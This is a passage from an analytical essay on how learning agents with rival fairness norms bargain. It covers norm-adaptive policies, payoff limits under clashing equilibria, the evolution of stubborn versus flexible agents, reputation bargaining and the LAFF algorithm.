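In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. Even LOLA, which was given no fairness rule, settled on B in some runs and S in others. The experiment can't show how often such clashes would happen by chance, because the researchers discarded utilitarian runs that had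 learned the equal outcome.

The agents failed for different reasons in the two games. In B and S, nobody gains from a mismatch, so amTFT doesn't count it as defection and has no way to respond. In the coin game, amTFT sometimes wrongly classifies a partner's use of a fairness rule as defection and punishes it.

### Agents that can switch rules

The proposed remedy, which Stastny and colleagues call a norm-adaptive policy, gives the agent a set of welfare functions. The agent starts with one and draws again from the set if its partner seems to be following a different function. It punishes only if the partner is defecting. The table gives the coin-game scores, with rows representing the player in the first seat.

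| First seat accepts | Second seat: utilitarian only | Second seat: inequality-averse only | Second seat: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with rival rules score 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other. The game's rules suggest that this may be because the first seat gains more from Cooperation coins, but this is a guess, since the paper's text doesn't specify which seat the coins favour. If so, an inequality-averse agent in the second seat takes Disagreement coins to catch up, and its utilitarian partner punishes it by refusing to collect anything. When they swap seats, the utilitarian agent never takes a Disagreement coin, and its partner wouldn't object if it did, so neither has a reason to punish the other. The demand game has a similar pattern, in that two modest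 demands lead to a deal and two ambitious ones don't.

One flexible agent is enough to recover most of the lost score, which rises from 0.12 to 0.91 if that agent is the first player and to 0.69 if it is the second. These scores describe the pair, so they don't show which agent gave way. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent that accepts either rule follows the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In the game with B and S, a flexible first player then earns 2 a round, compared with 0 if it held out and 4 if its partner gave way.

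An agent can protect itself by drawing its favourite rule more often, but the pair then loses deals. Suppose both agents draw again after every failed round. If each picks its favourite half the time, they waste one round on average before they match. If one agent picks its favourite 90% of the time while the other stays at half, they still waste one round on average, and the first agent gets its way in 90% of games. Every designer therefore has a reason to bias the draw, but two agents biased this strongly waste 4.6 rounds on average.

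### A limit on success with rival rules

Better engineering can't remove this conflict entirely. Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on what two agents with rival rules can earn together, when each rule would be an equilibrium if both players followed it.

Let u₁(X, Y) and u₂(X, Y) be the players' average payoffs when the first follows rule X and the second follows rule Y. U is the utilitarian rule and E is the egalitarian one. The first player prefers U, which gives payoffs of (4, 1), and the second prefers E, which gives payoffs of (2, 2). Suppose each follows the rule it prefers.

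- Both following U is an equilibrium, so the second player can't gain by switching to E. Therefore u₂(U, E) ≤ u₂(U, U) = 1.
- Both following E is an equilibrium, so the first player can't gain by switching to U. Therefore u₁(U, E) ≤ u₁(E, E) = 2.

Neither player can get more than it would under the other's rule, so the pair gets at most (2, 1), or 3 of the 5 points available. Simple agents do much worse, because an agent that always chooses B earns nothing against a partner that always chooses S. To reach the limit, the agents would have to recognise the clash, play B in a third of the rounds and S in another third, and deliberately fail in the rest.

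The paper states a more general version, in which each player's payoff is at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules, regardless of which player follows which rule. This doesn't follow from the equilibrium conditions alone. If the first player follows E and the second follows U, the same reasoning limits their payoffs to 4 and 2, while the paper's version would limit them to 2 and 1.

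A small change to the game shows that the difference is real. Suppose the players earn 2.5 and 1.4, instead of nothing, when the first chooses S and the second chooses B. Both original outcomes are still equilibria, since the first player's earnings would fall from 4 to 2.5 if it left B, and the second's from 2 to 1.4 if it left S. The mismatch is still wasteful, because taking turns between B and S would give them about 3 and 1.5. Yet both players earn more than the general version allows. The general version does hold when each player follows the rule it prefers, which is the case that matters for exploitation.

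In that case, an agent can beat the limit only by using a strategy that isn't part of an equilibrium. Suppose the first player normally chooses B but switches to S if its partner insists. With an egalitarian partner, it now reaches (2, 2) instead of at most (2, 1). But a partner that used to accept 1 can now get 2 by pretending to be egalitarian and insisting, so accepting 1 is no longer its best response.

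### Why deployers would choose stubborn agents

A company that deploys a bargaining agent can choose how stubborn to make it. Suppose stubborn agents always demand 7 of 10 units, while flexible ones accept 3 from them and split 5–5 with one another. Two stubborn agents get nothing when they bargain with each other. If all the other agents are flexible, a company that chooses a stubborn one earns 7 units per bargain instead of 5.

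Let p be the share of stubborn agents. On average, a stubborn agent earns 7(1 − p) and a flexible one earns 3p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.4. Stubborn agents earn more than flexible ones below that share and less above it, so the population should settle there. At that point, 16% of meetings fail and agents average 4.2 each, instead of the 5 they would earn if all were flexible.

More generally, if stubborn agents demand d and flexible ones accept the rest, the stubborn share is (d − 5)/5.

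| Stubborn demand | Stubborn share | Meetings that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

The population might not stay at 7 either. An agent that demanded 9 from the mixture in the middle row would earn 5.4, as long as flexible agents gave way to it too. The same incentive appeared in the study of Deal or No Deal with people, where a hard-bargaining self-play agent had the highest average payoff for itself.

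The example leaves out agents that accept half or more and refuse anything less. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply and bargainers can recognise each other's. If everyone knows the size of the surplus, evolution favours agents that insist on at least half, which leads to an equal split. In sufficiently noisy environments, adaptive agents survive alongside greedy, obstinate ones ("flexibility attracts greediness", as Ellingsen wrote in a 1995 working paper), and some negotiations fail.

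When added to the example, such fair-but-firm agents earn 5 in a population with no stubborn agents, just as flexible ones do. A newcomer that demands 7 reaches agreement only with flexible agents, so it earns more than 5 only if they make up more than 5/7, or 71%, of the population. But once 40% of agents are stubborn and the rest are flexible, a firm agent earns only 3, compared with 4.2 for the others. Firm agents can therefore keep stubborn ones out of a population, but an individual company has no incentive to introduce a firm agent once stubborn ones are established.

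### What greedy training partners teach

Whether training produces a firm or a yielding agent depends on how many of its partners are greedy and how they react to refusal. Suppose a share g of the pool always demands 7 and the rest always demand 5, and the agent must make a single demand without knowing which partner it has. Demanding 3 earns 3, while demanding 5 earns 5(1 − g) on average. If g is above 40%, the agent learns to concede to everyone. Below that, it learns to demand half and loses the deal with greedy partners.

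If the agent can recognise greedy partners during the game, their share of the training partners no longer matters. The agent learns to concede to them even if they are only one in a hundred, as it does with frozen exploiters in a league.

An agent learns to refuse only if some partners are bluffing. Suppose a fraction b of the partners that demand 7 would settle for 5 after a refusal, while the others would walk away. Refusing then earns 5b on average, which beats the 3 from accepting only if b is above 60%. If the others repeat their demand instead of leaving, the agent can refuse once and then concede. If the delay lowers its payoff by 0.2, refusing once is worthwhile when more than 10% are bluffing.

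A designer therefore has to decide how many bluffers to include in training, and a past population of partners may be a poor guide. If companies learn that the new agent concedes easily, more of them will deploy partners that demand 7 and never back down.

### Pretending to be obstinate

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) work out how long a bluff should last. In their model, each side may be an obstinate type, which always demands a fixed share, accepts anything at least as good and rejects everything else. A rational player can bluff by imitating this type. If the two sides make incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give in, and the delay makes the eventual deal worth less to both.

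Let player i demand the share αᵢ, lose value through delay at rate rᵢ, and be truly obstinate with initial probability zᵢ. Once the waiting has begun, player i gives in at the rate

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αⱼ − (1 − αᵢ)),

where j is the other player. This rate makes j indifferent between conceding and waiting a little longer. The numerator is what j loses by delaying the smaller share, and the bracket in the denominator is what j gains if i gives in first. The longer player i holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, and certainty would come after a time of

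Tᵢ = −log(zᵢ) / λᵢ.

In equilibrium, both players must reach certainty at the same moment. The player with the longer Tᵢ is weaker and makes up the difference by sometimes conceding at the start.

For example, suppose both players demand 7 of 10 points and discount payoffs at 10% per unit of time. The first has a 10% chance of being obstinate (z₁) and the second a 1% chance (z₂). Both give in at a rate of 0.075 per unit of time, so without an immediate concession, it would take about 31 units of time to be certain that the first player is obstinate and 61 for the second. The second player therefore concedes immediately with probability 1 − z₂/z₁, or 90%. A rational first player expects 6.6 points and a rational second player expects 3. If both had a 10% chance of being obstinate, neither would concede at the start, and each rational player would expect only 3 points. Delay and failed deals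 would then destroy much of the surplus.

A reputation for flexibility therefore hurts a player. As z₂ falls towards zero, the second player almost always concedes at once. An agent whose maker advertises it as able to agree with anyone would be in the second player's position, while a frozen agent with a fixed demand really is an obstinate type. In the model, delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very rare on both sides. If players can also imitate many different demands, their payoffs become inversely proportional to their impatience, so equally patient players split equally.

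Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation*. Their subjects imitated the obstinate types, as the theory predicts.

### Floors and partial refusal

The simplest protection is to set a minimum that the agent will accept. If flexible agents never accept less than 4, no stubborn agent can gain by demanding more than 6, and the first row of the table above shows that a demand of 6 does little damage. However, the agent then loses every deal with a partner that sincerely follows a 7–3 convention. Restricting the agent to impartial welfare functions also sets a kind of minimum, but it can't settle cases like (4, 1) against (2, 2), where each side has a reasonable argument.

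A gentler rule, described in a comment on the post *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, is to refuse unfair offers at random, often enough that greed lowers the other side's expected payoff. In the demand game, an agent could accept a demand of 7 with probability 0.7. The greedy partner would then average 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it could have had by asking for half. The agent would average 2.1, and the pair would get 70% of the surplus instead of the nothing they get if the agent always refuses. For a demand of 9, the acceptance rate has to be below 5/9, or about 56%.

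The (2, 1) limit follows the same logic, since an agent can let a partner keep its own idea of fairness as long as the partner doesn't gain from it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises a similar proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

Refusal deters greedy demands only if the other company knows about it or its agent can learn from being refused. Training against a pool of partners that never change would remove the habit of refusing, because accepting a demand for 7 every time earns 3 instead of 2.1. To prevent this, a designer would have to fix the refusal rate in advance or train with partners that adjust their demands.

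### Adapting without rewarding bullies

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, combine adaptation with a guarantee against some kinds of exploitation. Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), plays a known game for many rounds and switches between four modes:

- As a follower, it learns a best response to its partner. If this earns less than a fair share, it stops following and enforces a fair solution instead.
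- As a bully, it insists on the best terms that a purely self-interested partner would still accept.
- As an egalitarian leader, it insists on the fair solution and punishes departures from it.
- As a cautious player, it secures the most it can guarantee, unless its partner profits unfairly from this.

The agent starts by following, then tries bullying, following again, egalitarian leadership, following again, and finally caution. It switches modes only when its average reward falls clearly below the current mode's target. The fair solution maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over what each can guarantee alone.

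DiGiovanni and Tewari use the game of Chicken to illustrate the problem. Two players who both yield get 0.5 each. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25, and if both insist, they get nothing. The fair solution is to take turns insisting, which gives each an average of 0.625. Against a partner that always insists, the best response is to yield every time and take 0.25. LAFF instead yields on the partner's turns and insists on its own. This lowers LAFF's average to 0.125, but it also lowers the partner's from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 the partner would get by taking turns.

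They prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average reward approaches a suitable benchmark against several classes of partner, including non-exploitative fixed policies with limited memory, learners that accept any enforceable deal, and learners that accept only a fair one. They also prove that, if LAFF can enforce the fair solution, a fixed policy that tries to exploit LAFF is very unlikely to average more than its own fair share plus a margin that shrinks towards zero over a long game. The table gives average rewards from 11 test games. Bully is an algorithm that always holds out for favourable terms, and Q-learning is a standard learner that follows its partner.

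| First algorithm | Second algorithm | First's reward | Second's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| Bully | LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Bully | Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.51 |
| LAFF | Q-learning | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.56 |

LAFF makes bullying much less profitable, but it earns less against Bully than Q-learning does. It also exploits Q-learning, taking nearly as much from it as Bully does.

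When two users each choose among the eight algorithms tested, both choosing LAFF is an equilibrium, although a user who switched to M-Qubed would lose only 0.01 or 0.02. Bully paired with Q-learning is also an equilibrium, so stubborn and flexible agents can persist side by side. In a simulation where successful algorithms spread, LAFF took over the whole population on average. However, the simulation scored each algorithm by its reward in its worse seat, which favours even-handed play.

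These results are hard to carry over to ordinary negotiations. LAFF needs to know both players' payoffs, which Deal or No Deal hides, and the tests ran for 200,000 rounds. Even over that many rounds, in three games its losses relative to the benchmark kept growing against partners it should have handled well. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose algorithms that judge a strategy partly by how opponents would have reacted to it. They report more cooperative results in games such as Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome and so neither gains by being stubborn. Pedersen and Crandall (2026) still describe adapting to unknown partners in mixed-motive games as an unsolved challenge.

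The disagreement about fairness also arises again with LAFF. In the game with B and S, LAFF's fair solution gives the two players about 2.44 and 1.78. If LAFF is the second player and its partner always chooses B for utilitarian reasons, LAFF gets only 1 by following, so it punishes an honest partner as if that partner were a bully. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed fairness threshold may prevent cooperation with agents that follow other reasonable standards. Lowering the threshold to 1 would let LAFF accept B from the utilitarian partner, but also from a partner that chose it out of greed.
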